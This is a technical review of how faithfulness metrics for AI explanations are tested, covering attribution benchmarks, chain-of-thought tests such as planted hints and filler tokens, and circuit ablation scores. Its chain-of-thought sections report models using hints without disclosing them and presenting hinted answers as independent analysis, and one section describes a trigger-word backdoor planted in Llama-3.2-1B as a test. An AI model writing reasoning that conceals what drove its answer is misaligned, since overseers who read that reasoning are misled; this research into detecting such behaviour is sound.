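A model may ignore a planted shortcut, so planting one isn't enough to establish the right explanation. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained models on data designed to determine which features matter more. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a model asked to classify backgrounds could rely on the background alone, even if the planted foreground also predicts the answer. They retested another benchmark, in which the backgrounds of dog and bird photographs revealed the answer. A network trained on it was accurate on the animals alone and on the backgrounds alone, so the benchmark's assumption that a correct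 explanation must highlight only the background was wrong.

Their own design forces the model to use the shortcut:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and reassign the labels by tossing a coin, so that nothing in the photographs predicts them.
2. Alter every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, and leave the others alone.
3. Train a network on the result.
4. Keep it only if it is more than 95% accurate on new images.

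More generally, if each image keeps its original label with probability $r$, a network that ignores the alteration can expect an accuracy of at most

$$\max(r,\, 1 - r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, a network that ignores the alteration can be right at most 50% of the time, so one that is right 95% of the time must be using it. Almost all of a faithful attribution should then fall on the region where the alteration appears. This applies to unaltered images too, because the network can recognise them by the missing watermark.

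No method consistently managed this. SHAP did best, but on average it put only 69% of its attribution on a region that covered 40% of the image, and a random map would put 40% there. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. SHAP also found conspicuous watermarks more easily than faint ones, although people need the most help with the faint ones.

In a test on text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have relied on the articles. Yet articles received 8.6% of its total attention weight, close to their 7.9% share of the words.

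These experiments test explanation methods directly, without a faithfulness metric, but they can also show whether a metric ranks the best method first. Zhou and Shah tested comprehensiveness this way with planted sentences, and it ranked the wrong method first when both classes had clues.

### Networks built by hand

Writing a model's weights by hand instead of training it removes the remaining doubt about what the model uses. Chan and colleagues suggest testing metrics on models as transparent as a linear regression, and Barr and colleagues did much the same in their shuffling test, using a logistic regression.

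XAI-Units, by Lee and colleagues, is a larger collection of small networks that each isolate one kind of behaviour. In the "conflicting features" network, for example, one input cancels another. A hospital model might similarly treat a normal temperature as a good sign unless the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fevers.

Such tests are good at catching outright errors. In one network, some inputs added the same amount to every class and so couldn't affect the prediction, but DeepLIFT gave them large attributions. Lee and colleagues found that the implementation in Captum, a popular software library, differed from the method's original design. When they followed the original design, the error fell from 62.9 to zero.

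But even complete knowledge of the network doesn't determine which attribution is right, as the two loan letters showed. Lee and colleagues derive their answers by switching inputs to a baseline, usually zero. A method that measures something else, such as the slope at the input, can score worse even if it measures that correctly.

Lee and colleagues ran the same tests on networks they trained in the ordinary way, which gives some idea of how well the results generalize. The table shows the average squared error of each method's attributions for conflicting features.

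| Method | Hand-built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, by sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| LIME, with a penalty that favours few features | 0.092 | 0.113 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| LIME, without the penalty | 0.179 | 0.253 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |

Integrated gradients moved from joint third to first, although its lead over Shapley sampling was smaller than the variation between training runs. Lee and colleagues suspect that the hand-built network is unusually difficult for gradient-based methods. When one input cancels another, the gradients inside that network drop to zero, whereas a trained network probably spreads the cancellation over many units. The two worst methods were the same in both columns, so in this test the bad results carried over better than the good ones.

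The second column has its own uncertainty because the trained networks made errors. An attribution that described one of these networks perfectly could still differ from the answer key. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that success on hand-built networks doesn't guarantee success in the real world.

Their test on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, is closer to ordinary use. They trained the model further to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt, then measured how much of each attribution fell on that word. They made two versions, one of which responds to the trigger more reliably but is worse at other tasks. Five methods ranked in the same order on both versions, with occlusion first and integrated gradients last. Occlusion had an advantage because deleting the trigger word is enough to stop the response.

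The sizes of the scores differed between the two versions. Occlusion put 100% of its attribution on the trigger word in the more reliable version and about 8% in the other. Either the method failed on the second version or that version relied less on the trigger, and the test can't distinguish the two. Someone who tested only the first version would have picked the best of the five methods but badly overestimated how much of its attribution would fall on the trigger in the second.

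## Do the metrics work on explanations that language models write?

Suppose the lender has a language model decide on the application and write the refusal letter. The model might explain that the applicant's record "suggests difficulty in managing credit". Nobody can delete that reason from the application and run the model again, because it doesn't correspond to any single entry. An attribution or a rationale points to particular features of the input, but prose can combine features or cite facts that the model learned in training and that aren't in the prompt.

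The choice of test also depends on when the model writes its explanation. A model writes a chain of thought before its answer and reads it while answering, so an evaluator can alter the text and see if the answer changes. If the model writes its explanation after the answer, altering it can't change the answer, and the evaluator has to test it some other way.

### Testing explanations written after the answer

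One way to test a model's written explanation is to edit the input. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues insert words into the input until the model's answer changes, then check whether its new explanation mentions them. If it doesn't, they count the explanation as unfaithful, because it leaves out something that changed the answer.

They trained an editor to find such words. Depending on the model and dataset, its insertions changed the answer in up to 56.7% of cases, and in up to 46.4% it found an insertion that exposed an unfaithful explanation. Random insertions changed the answer less often, but when they did, the explanation was more likely to omit the inserted words. The measured rate of unfaithfulness therefore depends on which words the evaluator tries.

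The inference fails when an inserted word works by changing the meaning of the words around it. If someone inserts "former" before "customer", the model might accurately explain that the account is closed, without using the word "former".

Simulatability is the extent to which an explanation helps someone else predict the model's answer. The someone else is usually a second model, called the simulator:

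$$\text{simulatability} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

An explanation that reveals how the model works should make its answers easier to predict, but so can an explanation that gives the answer away. Any convincing argument for "no" will lead the simulator to predict "no", whether or not the model's answer depended on that argument. Measuring predictability this way again mixes up plausibility and faithfulness.

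### Damaging the chain of thought

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) alters the reasoning text instead. It does so in four ways, each of which misses something different.

| Test | What the evaluator does | Sign of unfaithfulness | Case where the inference fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short and asks for the answer | The answer stays the same | The remaining text already settles the answer |
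| Adding mistakes | Inserts an error and lets the model continue | The answer stays the same | The model notices the error and corrects it |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | The answer stays the same | The model can do the same reasoning without writing it down |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning and lets the model continue | The answer changes | The model ignores the text, so the answer stays the same and the text passes |

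A test that edits a model's written reasoning and checks whether its answer changes can give faithful and unfaithful text the same score. Suppose a model is working out a sum, and the evaluator changes a 48 to a 46. The model might write that 46 is wrong, restore the 48 and reach its original answer. Its text would be an honest record of the calculation, but the unchanged answer would count against it. Another model might continue from 46 without correcting it and still give the original answer, which would make its text misleading. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) cites work by Yee and colleagues showing that these faithful and unfaithful recoveries have distinct mechanisms.

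Lanham and colleagues found that the results varied considerably from task to task. Reasoning was the most faithful on AQuA and LogiQA by some margin, both when the researchers cut the text short and when they added mistakes. One explanation they suggest is that the models couldn't do these tasks well without writing out their reasoning and so relied on it more. If so, the tests partly measure how much a model needs its chain of thought to do the task. A stronger model could give an equally accurate account of its reasoning on the same problem and score worse because it could have solved the problem without writing that reasoning out.

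### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) object in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that tests like these measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with each other without examining the computation that produced them. Two models could behave identically throughout a test but work differently, just as the two sorting programs do, and they would get the same score.

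Their own test, CC-SHAP, looks at how the model uses its input:

1. Use SHAP to measure how much each word of the input contributed to the answer.
2. Do the same for each word of the explanation, and combine the results.
3. Compare the two sets of contributions on a scale from −1 to 1.

A high score means the answer and explanation drew on the same parts of the input. The test works for explanations written before or after the answer, and it doesn't require editing the input. In one set of results for chains of thought, average scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.18, which is little sign of consistency in either direction.

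Parcalabescu and Frank describe CC-SHAP, too, as a measure of self-consistency. It can miss a false reason that depends on the same input words as the model's answer. For example, when asked if Rihanna is a singer, a model might output "No, she is a lawyer" or "No, she is a researcher". These replies give different reasons but could depend on the same words of the question.

The objection is right about what the tests observe, but how much it matters depends on the kind of faithfulness one wants. If a faithful explanation only has to describe the model's behaviour, it is sensible to test whether the model behaves as its explanation implies. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) takes this approach, treating several chain-of-thought tests as forms of self-consistency and proposing to train models on them. Self-consistency is weaker evidence if the explanation has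 to describe the model's computation. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) notes that there is no gold standard when the model's underlying reasoning is unknown, and treats existing metrics only as proxies.

### Models that reach the same answer for different reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, try to supply the missing standard by editing the facts a model has learned. They edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

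A good metric, applied to the first copy, should therefore score "researcher" above "lawyer". A metric's *causal diagnosticity* is the share of pairs it gets right. This measure extends Chan and colleagues' idea from attributions to prose. They could use random numbers as the unfaithful explanation, but random text isn't an explanation.

There are four tasks:

- Fact-checking uses yes/no questions like the one about Rihanna.
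- Analogy uses questions such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". One copy believes that Paris is the capital of France, while the other believes that it is only a French city. Both should answer "France".
- Object counting asks, for example, how many items in a list are fruit. The two copies disagree about which items are fruit but should reach the same total.
- Multi-hop reasoning has 200 questions that require several facts, such as whether one actor has more children than another. The copies differ on one fact, but not by enough to change the answer.

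Zaman and Srivastava's two main models were Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the main experiments, they edited the models by stating the new facts in the prompt, and supplied ready-made explanations that mention those facts.

The main finding of the paper's first preprint was that all the metrics "often fail to surpass a random baseline". The filler-tokens metric scored 0.824 on fact-checking for Qwen but only 0.280 for Gemma. Paraphrasing was the most reliable metric, but it scored significantly above 0.5 in only five of the eight combinations of task and model. No metric scored significantly above 0.5 on multi-hop reasoning.

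The version published in November 2025 gives a very different picture.

| Task | Model | Filler, preprint | Filler, published | Paraphrasing, preprint | Paraphrasing, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Qwen | 0.824 | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.556 |
| Fact-checking | Gemma | 0.280 | 0.893 | 0.563 | 0.525 |
| Analogy | Qwen | 0.554 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.535 |
| Analogy | Gemma | 0.551 | 0.810 | 0.509 | 0.430 |
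| Object counting | Qwen | 0.432 | 0.630 | 0.609 | 0.425 |
| Object counting | Gemma | 0.266 | 0.843 | 0.581 | 0.385 |
| Multi-hop | Qwen | 0.515 | 0.682 | 0.510 | 0.448 |
| Multi-hop | Gemma | 0.470 | 0.585 | 0.535 | 0.525 |

The scoring had changed since the preprint, but the models and tasks were the same. The filler tokens metric now scored significantly above 0.5 in all eight combinations. Paraphrasing, the most reliable metric in the preprint, came last among the chain-of-thought metrics when Zaman and Srivastava combined all the pairwise comparisons.

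### How the scoring made the headline

The preprint counted ties as failures, the same rule that gave a binary (pass-or-fail) metric its 8.1% score in Chan and colleagues' study. Under this rule, the binary version of the filler tokens metric scored 0.008 for Qwen on fact-checking. The published paper counts a tie as half a success, and the score there is 0.500. If nothing else about the binary test changed, about 98% of the pairs were ties, since 0.008 plus half of 0.984 is 0.5.

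Simulatability rose from 0.013 to 0.501 on the same task and model. Both explanations in a pair argue for the same answer, so the simulator will usually predict that answer from either. The counterfactual edits test, which had scored 0.000 everywhere, has a more serious flaw. It requires the model to write a new explanation for the edited input, so it can't be used on explanations that someone else supplies. Zaman and Srivastava dropped the test from the published version.

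So the scores near zero, though poor, meant that these metrics mostly failed to distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, not that they scored the unfaithful ones higher.

Ties can't explain all of the change in Gemma's fact-checking score, though. Even if every failure in the preprint had been a tie, half credit would have raised the score from 0.280 to only 0.64, well short of 0.893. The rest of the change most likely comes from a change of sign. Let $z$ be the model's confidence in its answer with the explanation in place, and $z'$ its confidence after the evaluator replaces the explanation with dots.

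$$\text{preprint score} = |z - z'| \qquad \text{published score} = z - z'$$

Suppose Rihanna is a researcher in the prompt but a lawyer in the explanation. Removing this contradiction might make the model much *more* confident. The preprint's formula would reward the unfaithful explanation for this large change, while the published formula penalises it. Zaman and Srivastava note that the choice of formula has a significant impact, and the new formula makes more sense for filler tokens.

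Dropping the preprint's absolute value makes less sense for paraphrasing, because rewording a faithful text should not change the model's confidence. The published score, $1 - (z - z')$, gives 1.3 to a text whose paraphrase raises the model's confidence by 0.3, but only 1 to a text whose paraphrase leaves it unchanged. The absolute value seems better here, and paraphrasing's decline may be partly an artefact of dropping it.

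The analogy results are unreliable in either version. To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava measured which explanation in each pair the edited model predicted better. If the edit worked, this should be the faithful one. It nearly always was on fact-checking, but on analogies it was less than half the time, probably because the models had learned the real capitals too well for the edits to override them. When an edit fails, the wrong explanation may be labelled "faithful". CC-SHAP's very high score of 0.939 for Gemma's chain-of-thought explanations on analogies, against 0.318 for Qwen's, is therefore hard to interpret.

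The preprint's headline was too negative about filler tokens but roughly fair about the other metrics. Early answering did well on fact-checking, scoring 0.756 for Qwen and 0.838 for Gemma, but fell below 0.5 for both models on multi-hop reasoning. Filler tokens was the only metric that clearly beat chance for both models there, and it scored only 0.585 for Gemma.

Some of the differences between models came from crude alterations to the text. Early answering normally keeps only the first third, often cutting it off mid-sentence, so the model has to answer from an out-of-distribution input. Cutting the text at more natural places narrowed the gap between Qwen and Gemma on three of the four tasks.

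The success of filler tokens also may not fully carry over to ordinary use. Because the edited facts were in the prompt, a metric could succeed just by detecting which explanation contradicted the prompt. The explanations were also short statements written to mention the edited fact. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, they often failed to mention the edit on the analogy and counting tasks, and the metrics generally scored lower, though not significantly. These results don't show how well filler tokens would do on the long chains of thought that people now want to check.

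### Hints that a model uses without mentioning

The usual test of such explanations is to plant a hint. The evaluator asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with an addition such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the evaluator counts the reasoning as unfaithful unless it mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study to Young's, reports that Yanda Chen and colleagues used this kind of test and found faithfulness rates as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought.

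Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an explanation can be incomplete, as any readable text is, and still be accurate about what it includes. They planted hints for three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the chains of thought failed this test. They then ran two other tests on the chains that failed.

One test used filler tokens. The other, from *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), trains the model to forget a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. The filler-token test rated more than 20% of the failures as faithful in many settings, and 60% in one. For one of the Llama models, the unlearning test rated as faithful at least half of the failures it could evaluate, whatever the task or hint.

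So the reported rate changes with the test, as one would expect when the tests check different claims. Filler tokens and unlearning check whether the reasoning contributed to the answer, while planted hints check whether it disclosed a particular influence. Reasoning can easily contribute to an answer without disclosing such an influence. If a model refused an applicant because of her postcode, but wrote a paragraph about her debts before deciding, the paragraph might well have pushed it further towards refusal while leaving out the postcode, which she would still want to know about.

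Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning text. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given a question $x$ and reasoning $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing it. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\big]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\big]$$

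Giving the model the new reasoning without the hint measures the indirect effect. For the professor hint, this effect differed significantly from zero in all three small models on every dataset, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. This is good evidence that the reasoning influenced the answer. But it could have done so by arguing for the hinted answer on invented grounds, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning was accurate.

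They also argue that models mention the hint if sampled more times. They sampled many chains of thought per question and estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ mentions the hint, counting only samples that switched to the hinted answer. With the professor hint and $k = 16$, this probability was close to 0.9 for Gemma and below 0.5 for the other two models. With hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, more samples made little difference.

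This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its runs would also reach nearly 0.9 with 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the steady rise counts against the model being only occasionally faithful, but the probability of at least one mention in $k$ attempts must rise with $k$ unless the model never or always mentions the hint. People also normally read one chain of thought, not the best of 16.

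### The grader changes the rate too

Someone also has to decide whether a text mentions the hint, and Zaman and Srivastava used a language model as the judge. It agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but most texts contained no mention, so a judge could agree often just by answering no. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the filler and unlearning tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

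Young measured the effect of the grader. He collected 10,276 cases in which one of 12 open-weight reasoning models switched its answer to match a hint, and graded them all three ways. A search for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found that 74.4% acknowledged the hint. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases the search missed raised this to 82.6%. The figure was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 graded the cases, with instructions to decide whether the hint served as a *reason* for the answer.

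The overall rates hide larger differences between kinds of hint.

| Hint | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Unethically obtained information | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grading code | 80.6% | 77.7% |

(The paper's rates by kind of hint for the word search alone imply about 82% overall, which conflicts with the 74.4% it reports. The figures in the table do match the overall rates for their graders.)

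When the hint was an opinion, the panel method accepted 883 texts that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet accepted two that the panel method rejected. In a typical dispute, the text mentions that the professor suggested B, then presents B as the result of the model's own careful analysis. Young considers both verdicts defensible. But in every case in his data, the model had given a different answer without the hint, so a claim of independent analysis is suspect. Sonnet's stricter verdict therefore seems more accurate for anyone who wants to know what changed the answer. A bare mention is enough for someone who only needs an alert that the hint was there.

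The choice of grader also changed which model looked best. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67, though with only 12 models the 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90. DeepSeek-R1 got 94.8% from one grader and 74.8% from the other, compared with the 39% that Chen's team reported. (That study also used different prompts and another version of the model, so the grader isn't responsible for the whole gap.)

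Young recommends reporting a range from several graders, which would be an improvement, but he has no human labels to show where in the range the true value falls. All three graders also read only the text, so none can detect when the model used a hint and then described it in a misleading but convincing way.

### Tests that change the model

Unlearning avoids this problem because it alters the model instead of relying on a reader, but it has a problem similar to that of removing features. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that, in work by Mitsuhashi and colleagues, making a model forget irrelevant or shuffled text also changed the scores substantially. An answer may therefore change because the training damaged the model rather than because the forgotten step mattered. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought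 Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that the test also takes a lot of compute, since it needs a separate round of training for every step of the reasoning.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, use activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another run. They say this accounts for the model's computation without creating out-of-distribution inputs.

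*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) cites results in which the text-altering tests did worse than chance at separating faithful from unfaithful reasoning in constructed examples, and it reproduces the worse-than-chance result. It links the failure to cases where the model's answer is wrong, which are the cases people most want explained. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) tests its own new metrics by planting hints and contradictions, and reports that they can locate hidden dependence within the reasoning. Like the hint tests, this check covers only the influences that the researchers thought to plant.

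Developers can also train a model to score better on these metrics. The thesis that reported the trouble with unlearning did this with tests that alter the text and tests that alter the model, and found the two kinds "related but asymmetric". Raising a model's score on one kind therefore may not bring an equal gain on the other.

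## Do the metrics work on explanations of a model's internal parts?

Tests that only read or edit text can't distinguish two models that reach the same answers through different computations. A circuit should be easier to check because it specifies which parts of the model do the computing. Researchers can switch off those parts, or all the others, and see how the model's output changes.

The best-studied circuit is in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should write "Mary". Wang and colleagues searched by hand for the parts responsible and found attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another.

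To score a circuit, researchers measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer, then ablate everything outside the circuit and measure again. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, use this formula:

$$\text{circuit faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers. $m(M)$ is the gap in the full model, $m(C)$ the gap with only the circuit intact, and $m(\emptyset)$ the gap with everything ablated. If these are 3, 2.4 and 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.8, meaning it keeps 80% of the behaviour. This is the same idea as sufficiency for input features, except that higher is better.

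### Ways to switch off a part

Ablation requires a replacement value, just as removing an input feature requires a baseline. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe the main options:

- Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the part's average output over some collection of texts.
- Resample ablation, also called activation patching, uses the part's output on another text, such as the same sentence with different names.

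Zero is an arbitrary value and can push the model far from its normal operation. The other two stay closer to normal, but they delete only information that varies between the texts. If the next word should be a name in every text in the collection, the average output still carries that information.

Researchers also choose between ablating parts and ablating connections. Ablating a part replaces its output for every later part that receives it, while ablating one connection replaces it for only one later part. A circuit defined by its connections might include a head's link to one later part but exclude its links to the rest, and testing that distinction requires ablating connections.

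Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies of circuits and found that no two had made the same set of choices.

### One circuit with many scores

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2's preference for the right name. They had defined the circuit by its connections but tested it by ablating parts of the model, replacing each ablated part's output with an average. They counted each part as inside the circuit only at certain word positions. Miller and colleagues rescored the circuit with small changes to this procedure.

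| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of parts | Much higher |
| Resample instead of averaging | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Ignore word positions | Lower |
| Average the replacement values over more sentences | Higher |
| Test only sentences where the repeated name comes first | Higher than where it comes second |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

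Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, with connections and specific word positions, had a median score well over 100%.

The last row of the table depends on how the scores are averaged. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one sentence and by 0.1 on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 98%, but dividing sentence by sentence gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Miller and colleagues found real sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so even a good average can be far from the scores of many individual sentences.

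They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task" and demonstrate this on a tiny model compiled from a known program. At each position in a text, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection supplies only each character's position, which is the same for every text. This connection looks unnecessary under resample ablation, which replaces the position information with an identical copy, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it.

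Conmy and colleagues used resample ablation in three automatic methods for finding circuits, but graded the results against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and none of the methods recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues later graded the methods against the circuit that resample ablation requires, all three recovered it perfectly.

The conclusion fits the choice between zero and mean ablation well. Someone who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that determines that the next word is a name should use zero ablation, and someone who takes that as given should use mean ablation. The conclusion fits other rows of the table less well. Whether one averages or divides first doesn't define a different task for the model, so researchers could settle that choice by convention.

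### A share greater than one

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, got a score of 3.48, or 348%, which seems odd for a share of the model's behaviour. They studied sentences that are ambiguous at first, such as "After the politician signed the bill". This could continue with a comma, or with "was" if "the bill" is the subject of a new clause.

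Their circuits consisted of sparse-autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, often tens of thousands. People usually find these features easier to interpret than the model's neurons, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Here "feature" means a learned internal pattern, such as one that responds to the subjects of clauses, rather than a piece of the input.

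Faithfulness can exceed one because some features lower the answer's score, which $m$ measures. If one group of features adds 7 to the gap and another subtracts 5, the full model's gap is 2. A circuit with only the first group has a gap of 7, so its faithfulness is 7/2 = 3.5.

Hanna and Mueller think something like this happened. Their circuit of 65 features in Pythia-70m, a small language model, probably left out many features that favoured the comma. As they included weaker features, the score moved unevenly towards 1, but it came close only with many hundreds of features, too many to interpret by hand. Their formula also averages the ratios for separate sentences, so a few sentences with small denominators could have raised the score further. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) avoids this problem by dividing one average by another.

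The 3.48 doesn't mean the 65 features were irrelevant. When Hanna and Mueller turned features they had interpreted up or down, the model's preference reversed as expected, and changing random features had no such effect. But Hanna and Mueller couldn't claim to have found the whole mechanism.

Even a score of exactly 1 doesn't show that the model needs the circuit, because keeping a circuit tests only whether it is enough. Networks can be redundant in the same way as the loan model that penalised either of two bad marks. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts. Fourteen had a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but ablating the circuit cut the probability of the expected word to a fifth or less in only 11 cases.

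*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore adds a measure called "kill", the effect of removing the circuit divided by the effect of removing all the parts under study. If a circuit has high faithfulness and low kill, it can perform the task, but so can the rest of the model.

### Do the benchmarks rank methods consistently?

By 2025, researchers had begun to standardise these tests. SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, compares sparse autoencoders. MIB, by Mueller and colleagues, fixes the tasks, models and replacement texts in advance so that researchers can compare different kinds of method.

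MIB also splits faithfulness into two scores, because researchers had been using the word for two goals. Let $f(k)$ be the faithfulness of the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a share $k$ of the connections:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

CPR measures how well a circuit does the task, so higher is better. A lower CMD is better because it means the circuit more closely matches the full model, including the parts that work against the right answer. A faithfulness of 3.48 raises CPR but counts as an error of 2.48 in CMD.

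The table shows some of the results, with CMD in every column but the first. Edge patching resamples each connection separately and measures the effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates that effect with a gradient, which is much faster. The EAP-IG versions average several gradients, as integrated gradients does.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
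|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP, resampling | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The large gaps are fairly consistent, since every EAP variant easily beats random circuits in every column. The order among the good methods varies much more. Edge patching was best on the names task with GPT-2 but far behind on the same task with Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it measures each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once. One-at-a-time removal had this last problem on the loan application.

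The first column comes from a model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check whether each method ranked the true connections above the others. On this model, EAP did slightly better with averages than with resampling. In every other column, EAP scored better on CMD with resampling, by a wide margin on GPT-2. But CMD uses resampling, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this helps methods that also use it. The known circuit is in a different model from those scored with CMD, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it is a reason not to treat a better CMD score as proof of a better method.

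CMD also gives little weight to small circuits, which are the ones people can read. Suppose a method's circuits were useless with up to 5% of the model's connections and perfect with more. Its CMD would be about 0.05, better than any method scored on multiple choice with Llama. *Slaying the Hydra* proposes a summary that gives small circuits more weight.

A second part of MIB tests claims about where a model stores a particular quantity. To add 17 and 25, a model might store that it must carry a one. If researchers replace this with the value stored for 30 + 47, which has no carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Sparse-autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons in these tests. The method that uses the hypothesis to learn its features scored highest on average. When the quantity was Gemma-2's answer to easy science questions, this method averaged 88% across layers and neurons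 averaged 82%, but at the best layer neurons scored 99% and this method scored 94%.

Later results don't suggest that any single method is clearly ahead. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods was particularly effective for finding circuits in a competition built on MIB. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that scores also depend on the exact sentences used. One circuit, with 5% of GPT-2's connections, had a faithfulness of 0.07 on the two-person sentences used to find it and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on another variant of the task scored 0.42 on the same two-person sentences.

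### SHAP on internal features

One can also skip circuits and use an ordinary attribution method to rank internal features. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tried this on GPT-2 Small, using a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features:

1. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the features and predicts whether a film review is positive.
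2. They used SHAP to attribute the probe's output to the features, and averaged the attributions over 2,000 reviews.
3. They increased each of 116 features in GPT-2 and recorded how far its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved.
4. They compared the attributions with these effects, both for size and for direction.

| Ranking, linear probe | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
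|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP tracked the size of the effects weakly and their direction not at all, while the probe's own weights did the reverse. Integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input give the same numbers as SHAP here, because all three reduce to one formula for a linear probe:

$$A_j = w_j(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

$w_j$ is the probe's weight on feature $j$, $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average over the 2,000 reviews, and $\mu_j$ is its average over 100 background reviews.

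This formula makes the result on direction less surprising. Both averages come from random samples of the same collection, so chance largely determines whether $\bar{x}_j$ is above or below $\mu_j$, and therefore the sign of the attribution. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against averaging signed attributions than against using SHAP on a single review. Xie and Al-Moubayed's other results partly support this. When they ablated features that were active in a given review, attributions for that review had a better but still weak average correlation with direction, 0.144, compared with −0.311 for the averaged attributions.

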